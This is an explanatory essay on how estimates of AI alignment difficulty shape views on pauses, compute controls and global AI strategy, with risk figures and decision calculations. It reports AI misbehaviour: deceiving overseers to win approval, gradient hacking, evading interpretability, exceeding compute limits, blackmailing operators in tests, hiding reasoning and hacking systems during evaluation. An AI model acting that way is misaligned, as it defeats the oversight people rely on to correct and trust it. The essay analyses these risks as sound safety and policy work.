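# How beliefs about the difficulty of AI alignment relate to positions on AI governance

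## What alignment difficulty means and how widely estimates differ

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that determine who may build advanced AI, how quickly and on what conditions. People's views on the two are often related. Many who expect alignment to be extremely hard want governments to halt the development of more capable systems. Those who expect it to be manageable tend to worry more about who will control the systems, and some want developers to publish them for anyone to use. The technical belief may produce the political one, which is the most obvious explanation, but there are other possible explanations, and testing them requires being clear about what people disagree on when they disagree about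 difficulty.

Alignment difficulty means how much people must discover and do before they can align very capable AI systems well enough to avoid catastrophe. It is a fact about the research problem, whereas a risk estimate, which researchers often call p(doom), is one person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That probability depends on how difficult the person thinks alignment is, but also on their timelines (how soon they expect AI that can do most economically or scientifically important work), how likely they think misuse is (harm that people do with an AI system that does what they ask), and their guesses about how companies and governments will behave in the meantime.

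Suppose Ana and Ben both put p(doom) at about 20%. Ana thinks that an attempt to align superhuman AI would fail half the time and that failure would be fatal, but she gives only a 40% chance that anyone will build such a system (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Ben is sure that someone will build it and gives alignment a 95% chance of success, but he sees a 16% chance that people will catastrophically misuse the system if alignment succeeds (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16 ≈ 0.2). They would give the same answer to a survey that asked only for p(doom), even though Ana has a reason to want nobody to build the system and Ben has a reason to care who controls it.

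In practice, too, researchers' pessimism about AI can depend on more than how technically difficult they think alignment is. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, called it "flatly false" that his pessimism comes from thinking the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. A big part of it came from seeing almost nobody work on the obstacles he considered central. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called alignment a solvable problem in a 2024 profile, TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, but added that progress was slow. Two years later, he put the chance that everyone dies at about half. These statements are compatible because a solvable problem can still be deadly if people build dangerous systems before they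 solve it. If alignment needs twenty years of work, for example, the risk is much greater if those systems are five years away than if they are forty years away.

### Three scenarios and ten levels

*Core views on AI safety*, published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2023, divides the possible difficulty of alignment, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. The document names two: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers they rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system supplies much of the feedback based on written principles. The main dangers are then misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible,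 but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic linked each scenario to a different course of action. It expected to turn some of its effort toward helping policymakers with structural risks in the optimistic case, to find and spread safe training methods in the intermediate case, and to sound the alarm in the pessimistic case. For a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it mentioned halting AI progress while safety research caught up. The company declined to say which scenario it thought was true, and said finding out would be hard because the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful systems. It also conceded that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development" in expecting rapid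 and far-reaching AI progress.

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, had sketched a finer spectrum than these three bins in a thread of posts. He put building a steam engine near the easy end, the Apollo program further along, and solving P versus NP, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, further still. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) turned the idea into a scale, where each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a very large scale.

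| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding plainly bad objectives; capable systems otherwise do the commonsense thing |
| 2 | Careful RLHF across a wide range of situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, with AI feedback to cover cases that human ratings miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve |
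| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out in advance, because experiments come too late |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing; aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

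At levels 1 to 3, things go wrong much as they do in ordinary software. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (Martin, 2024), a follow-up to the scale, describes an automated research system that tried to get around limits on its computing time and downloaded software libraries without permission. Its objective included finishing the research but no limit on resources. The system did not try to hide this, and its developers caught it. Patches, incident reports and more careful feedback work against such failures if progress is slow enough for people to keep up.

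The break after level 3 rests on an assumption that Martin takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Martin assumes that a system that understands its own situation and gets perfect ratings from human judges has probably learned to predict what the judges will approve, rather than acquired the goal its developers intended. The reason is that a system that predicts approval scores higher where the judges are mistaken, since it tells them what they wrongly believe. On questions the judges can check, both kinds of system give the same answers, so good test results cannot distinguish them.

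The follow-up illustrates this with an imaginary assistant called Helper, which gives accurate information because its training penalizes false answers. It does very well on truthfulness tests. Then a user asks whether a new economic policy will raise or lower the budget deficit, a question that human experts cannot analyze. The true answer would go slightly against the overseer's bias, and nobody can penalize a false one in time, so Helper gives a false answer.

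At levels 4 and 5, feedback on behavior still works, but the judge must be better than an unaided human. By level 6, even perfect feedback on behavior fails, because the system behaves well as part of a long plan and will pass up small chances to misbehave. Researchers would need to look inside it. A level 7 system defeats that too, either by altering its internal processes to evade the inspection tools or by gradient hacking, which means sabotaging its own training to protect its goal. People can still contain and study it.

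On Martin's scale of alignment difficulty, researchers cannot solve the problem through normal, incremental science above level 7. Martin follows Soares, who expects a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in generality and strategic awareness that makes earlier alignment techniques obsolete. Researchers might suppress deception in every system up to human level, then find that the same methods fail on the next one and that their apparent progress was an illusion. Level 8 leaves some hope of a solution in theory, level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, and level 10 leaves no hope of a technical solution.

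The scale is ordinal, so it ranks levels of difficulty without measuring the distance between them. Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, so someone at level 6 isn't necessarily twice as pessimistic as someone at level 3, and a group's answers shouldn't be averaged. Martin also calls the order "my own attempt" and allows that interpretability could turn out to be easier than scalable oversight, even though it is higher on the scale. The scale is useful for showing why misuse needs separate treatment. If transformative AI arrives, the danger from people misusing an aligned system is the same however hard it was to align. Misuse therefore makes up a larger share of the total risk if alignment is easy, and Martin uses this point to build a rough map of strategies.

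### From near-certain ruin to one percent

Estimates differ partly because people define the task differently, so two researchers could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about how hard alignment is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, set a standard that sounds low when he wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a higher standard, which includes being able to get a significant portion of superintelligence's benefits from the superintelligent systems themselves. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks people need only align a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research, which can then take on the harder job.

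In June 2022, Yudkowsky argued that humanity is not on course to clear even the low bar. He does not claim that alignment is impossible, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He attributes the difficulty to what he calls the first critical try. Developers have to train a system while it is still too weak to kill anyone, because training works by letting the system make mistakes and correcting them. They then have to rely on it at a level where a mistake is fatal and nobody can learn from it. Good behavior must carry over from the safe conditions to the dangerous ones, and some problems, such as a system deliberately deceiving its operators, may appear only late in training or only under the dangerous conditions. Time is also limited, because Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading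 developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Soares gave his reasoning on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He argued that today's systems already show signs of strange drives that nobody intended, and that if developers grow them into much smarter systems with similar drives, those systems will rearrange the world for their own purposes and people will die as a side effect.

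The argument depends heavily on how different the dangerous conditions are from the safe ones. If capability rises in small steps and each generation of systems is a fair guide to the next, developers get many attempts, each somewhat more serious than the last, instead of a single critical one. Most of the disagreement among researchers with less extreme views is about how different the two conditions are.

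In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay that TIME published on October 3, Irving (2026) estimated "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and argued for pausing now. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research nonprofit. He said he was not claiming precision. His figure reflects fundamental debates that he does not expect anyone to resolve in time, so it is a different kind of estimate from a 50% calculated from measured quantities.

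His reason is that he distrusts generalization, the way a model behaves in situations unlike its training. In an interview recorded in June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Irving described work at DeepMind around 2022 on a model called Sparrow. The team had trained it fairly successfully to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after they taught it poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving expects a more serious "phase shift" once models pass human level. *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* summarizes his view that people can usually tell whether a model's work is good until that point, after which models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. The interviewer objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones generalize better. Irving partly agreed, but thought it unwise to rely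 on this as much as the companies do.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). On Olah's graph, he put substantial probability on the Apollo region and was somewhat skeptical of the P versus NP region. But he worries that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still read what a model did and judge it, and models that misbehaved in tests have mostly written out their bad reasoning where anyone could see it.

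Hubinger also broke the problem into parts. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself create a catastrophic alignment problem. He gave 10–15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects for a misaligned character, and 20–25% for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering resources and influence is useful. By November 2025 he had cut the pre-training figure to 1–5% because large models had continued to behave like predictors. He still considered long-task training the most worrying part, because developers had not yet done much of it. Estimates based on evidence should change in this way, with each part revised when relevant results come in and untested parts left unchanged.

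In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reproduces the post, in which Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from existing models low. Because his figure is a lower bound on the chance of extinction within a decade, it should not be read as a revision of the 2024 percentages. It is close to what other researchers have said. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found a typical answer of 10% for the chance of humanity losing control of advanced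 AI.

Leike works at the same company, and Hubinger thanks him for comments on the 2025 essay. They agree about most of the facts. In his January post, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) accepts that researchers are working "on easy mode" while they can still understand what models produce, and that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved. Yet he also writes, "This is the most optimistic I've been about alignment". They differ because Leike has a smaller target, a human-level automated researcher. It would work in a field that its overseers know well, so they could read and check its output. He also expects the path from today's models to be continuous.

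Hubinger thinks the plan is very good but gives reasons it may fall short. The automated researcher must itself be trustworthy, which might require solving some of the hard problems first, and a race between companies might leave too little time. A commenter on Leike's post argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would share the same blind spots. The commenter added that every step of research involves small judgments, and nobody can check them all. Leike proposes replicating results many times, but this does not obviously help if the replications share the error.

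At the optimistic end of the range, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". They argued that developers choose what a system sees, and that training adjusts whatever inside it contributes to a bad answer, which leaves little room for hidden desires. Parents have no comparable control over a child. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI systems that would work like brains, welcomed the essay as substantive but was much more pessimistic in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He expects future AI to reach new ideas by thinking alone, in which case controlling what it sees would give developers much less control over what it comes to believe and want. The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. The 1% estimate also predates the long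 reinforcement-learning runs that worry Hubinger most.

### Evidence from recent models

The more hopeful researchers point to how much companies have learned about alignment training since 2023. At Anthropic, an auditing model puts the model under test in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to elicit bad behavior; another model grades the result. Leike reports that, on this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 of September 2025 was far better aligned than the models of the previous May, and Opus 4.5 of November was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over the same period. He thinks the most important lesson is how little work was needed. In simulated workplaces, models sometimes turned on their operators, for example by blackmailing them. His colleagues reduced the rate to essentially zero with some example answers, training prompts and synthetic data, and it stayed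 there in later models. Scores on fixed tests and users' impressions also improved, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to pass one test.

Leike's team checked whether the models behaved well only because they had learned to recognize tests. They found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated and removed it. The finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. If the model had behaved well mostly because it knew it was being tested, reducing that awareness should have made its behavior worse. This supports the optimists' view, although Leike says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

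Pessimists argue that models are becoming harder to monitor. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Irving's TIME essay, reports his view that the most capable recent models increasingly conceal their thoughts. This matters for Hubinger's argument, made a year earlier, that the known cases were easy partly because the models wrote down their misaligned reasoning. There have also been incidents outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. Maxwell reports that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing models' reasoning, told readers that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

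The hacks are alarming, but they are stronger evidence of present carelessness than of how difficult alignment is. A system with a badly specified objective will break out of a test environment even in a level 2 world, as Martin's research system tried to do on a smaller scale. Concealment is more informative, because levels 4 and above are defined by what overseers cannot see. But much of what researchers know about concealment comes from what Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes as "model organisms", artificial set-ups in which researchers try to get a model to misbehave so that they can study it. When they succeed, they show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would arise by itself.

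*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, takes the middle view that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the rising stakes. This view is compatible with almost any position on superintelligence.

Anthropic gave the reason in 2023. Evidence changes a belief only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose good audit results from models below human level are 90% likely if alignment is easy and 80% likely if it is very hard, because even a project that will eventually fail would look fine at this stage. Someone who starts at even odds should then put the probability that alignment is easy at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Someone who thinks that stubborn, well-hidden failures would already have appeared if alignment were very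 hard might replace the 80% with 30% and end at 75%. These figures are invented, but Leike, who is optimistic, and Irving, who is pessimistic, disagree in this way. The audits don't determine the second number, so people base it on their theories and temperament, and possibly on what they would like to be true.

### Four policy questions and four explanations

The estimates matter for policy in four areas. The most direct is a pause, in which one developer or all of them stop training more capable systems, for a time or until some condition is met. The second is compute controls, which are rules on the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI, such as export limits, reporting duties and caps on the size of training runs. The third is open release, which means publishing a model's weights (the numbers set by training) so that anyone can run and modify the model. Once copies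 have spread, the developer cannot take them back. The fourth is who decides what values AI systems follow, whether companies, users, governments or the public. Soares thinks that working out how to make a powerful AI pursue any chosen goal is harder than choosing the goal, and to someone who agrees, a dispute over which goal to choose can look premature.

If people who think alignment is very difficult turn out to favor pauses and strict controls, this pattern could have arisen in four ways, and more than one may apply to the same person.

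A person's estimate of how hard alignment is may determine which policy they support. For example, someone might study the technical problem, conclude that it is hard, and support a halt to AI development for that reason. If so, a new technical result should change their difficulty estimate first and their policy view second, even when the new view is awkward for their career or friendships.

Causation could also run the other way. A researcher whose employer is building advanced AI has a motive to find alignment tractable, and a campaigner for a halt has a motive to find it hopeless. If these motives affect estimates, the estimates should shift after a new job or a public commitment, even without technical news. Nolan quotes Marks as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that working at an AI company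 makes people complacent. But this is one insider's impression, and people can be very concerned about a danger while being confident that their own company is the right one to handle it.

A common cause might produce both the belief that alignment is hard and support for emergency measures. People who expect advanced AI soon think the research is less likely to be finished in time, which they can easily report as "alignment is hard", and they also find emergency measures more reasonable. Trust in governments could work similarly. Someone who thinks regulation usually does harm may resist both government intervention and the claim that alignment is hard enough to require it. If so, the link between beliefs about difficulty and policy positions should weaken or disappear among people who share the same timelines or the same trust in governments.

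Selection can make groups differ without anyone changing their mind. People join organizations that suit their views and leave those that do not, so each group becomes more uniform than the population it drew from. The differences between groups should then be visible when people arrive and grow little afterward. Irving suspects that something like this happens at the AI companies, an "evaporative cooling" based on how much people believe that good behavior will generalize. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this when both worked at OpenAI, and that they sketched out the disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019.

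## How an estimate of difficulty becomes a preference between policies

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) sets out one way of reasoning from an estimate of alignment difficulty to a policy preference. It plots difficulty, on the ten-level scale, against how soon transformative AI will arrive, and assesses which of three broad strategies would do best at each point.

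### The three strategies and where each does best

Under Cooperative Development, private companies keep building AI while national and international rules favor the trustworthy ones. These companies use their head start to build aligned systems that protect everyone else, for example by strengthening defenses against cyberattacks and new pathogens. No single company or government controls all these systems. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States, perhaps with its allies, takes charge of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. It then uses its lead to stop others from getting dangerous systems. Under a Global Moratorium, countries agree to slow or stop development above some level of capability until research and institutions have caught up. They do this by controlling large training runs and the sale of advanced chips.

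The paper places Anthropic in the first of the three camps, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in the second, and MIRI in the third.

They measure timelines by how long it will take until systems can fully replace a human remote worker. They also sort the ten levels of difficulty into three bands: current techniques are enough at levels 1 to 3, experimental techniques are enough at levels 4 to 7, and neither is enough at levels 8 to 10.

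| Difficulty | Over 20 years away | 5 to 20 years away | Under 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Strategic Advantage, or a Global Moratorium if only about three years remain |
| Levels 4–7 | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions; a case for Strategic Advantage at levels 5–6 | Strategic Advantage or a Global Moratorium |
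| Levels 8–10 | Cooperative Development | Global Moratorium, most clearly under 10 years | Global Moratorium |

If alignment is very difficult, the case for a moratorium is that the winner of a race gains nothing if nobody can control what they have built. Martin calls this a "suicide race", in which it makes no difference who wins. Strategic Advantage therefore makes sense only if alignment is solvable. It also depends on short timelines, because a country that starts racing early provokes its rivals and speeds everyone up without securing a lasting lead.

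Around levels 5 and 6, one attraction of Strategic Advantage over Cooperative Development is that a single national project can put as much effort into alignment as its leaders choose. Under Cooperative Development, regulators would have to get the same effort from several competing companies, often with ambiguous evidence that anything was wrong.

Two of the table's entries are exceptions to the pattern that pessimism about alignment leads to support for a moratorium. If transformative AI is more than twenty years away, the authors prefer Cooperative Development even when alignment is very hard, because a safer kind of AI might appear in that time and campaigners would use up their political influence too early. If it is only about three years away, a moratorium becomes attractive even when alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse or for conflict between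 states.

### What the map assumes

Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle, but they do not think all three are equally likely to happen. In their view, people working on AI governance could persuade governments and companies to adopt Cooperative Development most easily, Strategic Advantage less easily and a Global Moratorium least easily. They leave this ranking out of the map, which compares the strategies as if each were available. The most common practical objection to a moratorium, that governments could never enforce one, therefore does not affect where a moratorium appears in the table.

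They also assume that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the strategies, which they admit is unrealistic. A person who expects Strategic Advantage to start a world war may reject it everywhere on the map, but should still reject it less firmly if alignment turns out to be easier or timelines shorter. The map is more useful for predicting how someone's preferences should shift after they change an estimate than for predicting which strategy they will end up choosing.

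The axes are also correlated with other variables. The authors expect short timelines to go with fast takeoff, and hard alignment to go with attack being easier than defense, because people cannot build reliable defensive AI if they cannot align it. Part of the apparent effect of difficulty on strategy therefore comes from this balance between attack and defense. Someone who thinks alignment is easy but vaccines will never keep up with engineered pathogens would have reasons to favor a moratorium that are unrelated to the difficulty of alignment.

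Martin has separately complained that people's beliefs about two of the inputs are correlated when they should not be, since the hostility of foreign governments has no bearing on how hard a technical problem is. In Martin's impression, most people who see China, Russia and other authoritarian states as a serious threat want to race and think alignment will not be too difficult, while people who fear an arms race tend to play down the authoritarian threat. If this is accurate, some people are not basing their strategy on separate estimates, and a common cause or a policy preference that shapes the estimate must explain part of the pattern. But it is only an impression, and the leaders of AI companies, whom Martin includes among those who want to race, also have commercial reasons to want this.

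### A worked illustration

A small calculation can put back the feasibility that the map leaves out. All the numbers in it are invented. Let r₀ be the risk of catastrophe if companies build very capable AI now, and r₁ the risk if they build it after a successful pause. A pause may also fail, perhaps because one country cheats or because the work moves elsewhere, and f is the risk in that case. Let s be the chance that an attempted pause succeeds, and c the share of the value of a good outcome that people lose by waiting for it. If a catastrophe is worth 0 and a good outcome without delay is worth 1, trying a pause is better than building now when

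s(1 − r₁)(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − f) > 1 − r₀

The right-hand side is the expected value of building now. The left-hand side is the value of a successful pause times its probability, plus the value of a failed pause times its probability. With c at 0.02, three sets of estimates give very different answers.

| Case | r₀ | r₁ | f | Value of building now | Value if the pause succeeds | Value if it fails | Try a pause if s exceeds |
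|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.970 | 0.96 | No value is high enough |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.882 | 0.65 | about 0.22 |
| Hard | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.490 | 0.03 | about 0.04 |

The last column comes from comparing the possible loss from a pause with the possible gain. In the moderate case, a failed pause loses 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05 and a successful one gains 0.882 − 0.70 = 0.182, so the attempt breaks even when s is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.182), or about 0.22. In the easy case, a successful pause halves the risk, but that adds only one percentage point and the delay subtracts nearly two, so even a pause that is certain to work is a mistake.

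In the hard case, people have almost nothing to lose by attempting a pause. Even if a failed pause made catastrophe certain (f = 1), an attempt would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 10% chance of success. A person who accepts these estimates can think a treaty is very unlikely and still campaign for it, so they often don't change their position when told that governments will probably refuse.

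The moderate case is much more sensitive to how much harm a failed pause would do. If failure raises the risk only from 0.30 to 0.31, the attempt is worth making at any chance of success above about 5%. If failure raises the risk to 0.45, the chance must exceed 45%. Two people who agree on how hard alignment is and how much a successful pause would help could therefore still take opposite sides because they disagree about the harm from a failed one. Difficulty largely settles the question at the extremes, but in the middle the answer depends on feasibility and on what happens after a failure. Joe Carlsmith supports significant efforts at restraint, but he writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the trade-offs could turn against the available options even while significant misalignment risk remains.

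All three cases assume that a failed pause is worse than no pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways this could happen. For example, a pause could drive development toward less scrupulous groups, exempt national security and so move the work into the military, or come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

The economist Li Gan (2026) found another in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which uses a mathematical model of a leading country and a rival six months behind it. If the rival keeps racing, some rules that slow the leader's companies reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. One such rule, a monthly ceiling on risk, slows the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and so lets the rival catch up at high capability. The result depends on assumptions about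 the rival, but it shows that a well-meant rule can make f larger than r₀.

The value of c, the loss from delay, is also open to dispute. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. His basic model gives them 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if things go well. On those figures, waiting ten months loses about 2% of expected life, which matches the c in the table, but waiting ten years loses about a fifth. In the moderate case, even a fully successful ten-year pause would then be barely better than building now. Someone who also counts future generations would see ten years as a tiny fraction of what is at stake. The easy case also depends on c, because a successful pause is a mistake there only if c is more than about 1%.

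### Whether time makes alignment easier

In the hard case, the argument for a pause depends on it reducing the risk from 0.95 to 0.50. More time helps with some difficulties, because researchers can run more experiments, develop a theory or find a safer design, but it might not help with others. Someone who thinks that people can never control a system much smarter than themselves (level 10 on Martin's scale) has no reason to expect a ten-year pause to help.

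A temporary pause cannot be worthwhile if it leaves the risk unchanged (r₁ = r₀). At a risk of 0.95, building now is worth 0.05, while building after a successful pause is worth 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, because people lose something by waiting and the danger is the same. This holds at any other level of risk, so even a very high estimate supports either a lasting ban or no pause at all.

Choosing between building and prohibition also depends on how good the future would be without such AI. Let v be the value of that future as a share of the value of a good future with it. A prohibition that holds is better than building when v is greater than 1 − r₀. If the risk r₀ is 0.95, v need only exceed 0.05, so almost anyone who values the present world would prohibit. If the risk is 0.30, v must exceed 0.70. People who agree that time will not help can still disagree about prohibition, because some think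 humanity is losing a great deal by living without superintelligence and others think it is doing fairly well.

Bostrom's model has the same structure with different numbers. If people have 40 years of life left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, v is about 0.03, and launching superintelligence immediately increases the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year and works out the best time to launch. The best time is when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk enough to make up for the deaths from ordinary causes during that year. Part of the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how the best time depends on the initial risk and how quickly research reduces it.

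| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 4.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years | Wait 2.0 years |

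If safety research makes no progress, the best choice is to launch now or never. If progress is very fast, the wait should be short because researchers soon finish the useful work. A long wait makes sense only if the initial risk is high and progress is slow but real. On this model, if the initial risk is 50%, someone who expects safety research to reduce it by 1% a year should launch immediately, while someone who expects 10% a year should wait more than nine years.

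These results rest on strong assumptions about what matters. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they must wait for it, the centuries that superintelligence might add count for much less, and with no safety progress Bostrom's answer is already "never" at an initial risk of 50%. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, and counting them would greatly increase the loss from a catastrophe. The model assumes that a single decision-maker can choose the launch date. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

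Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a second model centered on this unknown rate. The model separates the risk of using a powerful system, which builds up every month, from the risk of training a more powerful one, which comes with each gain in capability. A pause stops only the training risk. If researchers learn nothing during a pause, it slightly increases the total risk, because existing systems keep running.

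Gan's scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* begins with AI that can automate software engineering and ends, 18 months later if development continues at full speed, with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe over that period from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause reduces this to 40%. This setting implies that a year of research makes every later system about 64% less dangerous at each moment. If researchers learned half as much in that year, the risk would be about 56%. Because Gan assumes the reduction from 75% to 40%, the model cannot be evidence that a pause would achieve it.

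The second model does show how much can depend on that assumption. Suppose a government wants to keep the risk to roughly 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than twelve months, about the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The final system in Gan's scenario starts out about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. With every chip devoted to safety, that takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both goals.

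Most advocates of a moratorium expect the extra time to help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a long moratorium may be the only way to get enough time to solve critical safety problems, and that countries could lift it once they have justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. In the meantime, countries might run a slow international research project, allow more kinds of AI as their understanding improves, and prepare for lost jobs and new weapons. Such preparation could reduce overall risk even if alignment became no easier.

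Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to think that time can help, although they are nearly certain of disaster under present conditions. Bostrom points out that they propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. They suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could guide the world through that transition. On this view, alignment could be solved given a great deal of time, though ordinary research may not be enough.

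The map groups levels 8 to 10 into a single top band of difficulty, which obscures this distinction. A long moratorium could be useful at levels 8 and 9, where researchers might still find a solution. At level 10 they cannot find one, so a moratorium that countries intend to lift only postpones the disaster. If researchers cannot tell whether a system is safe or is hiding its intentions, they may also never be justifiably confident that it is safe, in which case a moratorium meant to be temporary would never end. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause can go wrong, but someone who believes alignment is at level 10 would consider it a success.

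### Unequal losses

The map shows the best strategy for each level of alignment difficulty, but nobody knows which level is the real one. A commenter on the article objected that ignoring this uncertainty makes Cooperative Development and Strategic Advantage look better than they are. The commenter argued that an unnecessary moratorium delays AI's benefits by some years, while failing to impose a necessary one may lose everything. On this view, even a modest chance that alignment is hard favors a moratorium, and the other two strategies are right only for someone who is extremely confident that it is easy. The commenter made an exception for people who expect a moratorium to prevent beneficial AI permanently.

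The earlier calculation supports much of this. Suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, with the risks given above for each, and that nobody can find out which before deciding. Suppose too that a pause is equally likely to succeed in both cases.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Try a pause if s exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2% | No value is high enough |
| 5% | about 0.61 |
| 10% | about 0.36 |
| 20% | about 0.20 |

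A pause that was certain to succeed would be worth having if the chance that alignment is hard were above about 2.2%, so a person could be 95% confident that alignment is easy and still want one. But feasibility still matters, because at a 10% chance of hard alignment, a pause would need a better than one-in-three chance of success to be worthwhile. That is more than many supporters of a pause would claim.

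Martin conceded in reply that the map's preferences assume certainty about difficulty and timelines, and that a model with full probability distributions would probably favor a moratorium more heavily, especially if it gave significant weight to short timelines or hard alignment. But Martin disagreed that attempting a moratorium risks only delayed benefits. A country might attempt one, lose its lead and then see someone else build a catastrophically misaligned system that it could otherwise have defended against, which would be as large a loss as the one the commenter feared. Since a moratorium is also the least likely of the three strategies to be adopted, Martin thought that campaigning for one was not necessarily the safer choice.

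Martin called a half-successful moratorium "the worst of all worlds", provided that alignment is feasible. If alignment is hopeless, a botched pause would do little harm, since disaster was coming anyway. But if it is feasible, careful developers might have built protective systems in time, and a pause that binds only them removes that chance. In the calculation, this means a higher f in the easy case. With a 10% chance that alignment is hard, raising that f from 0.04 to 0.12 increases the required chance of success from 0.36 to about 0.72.

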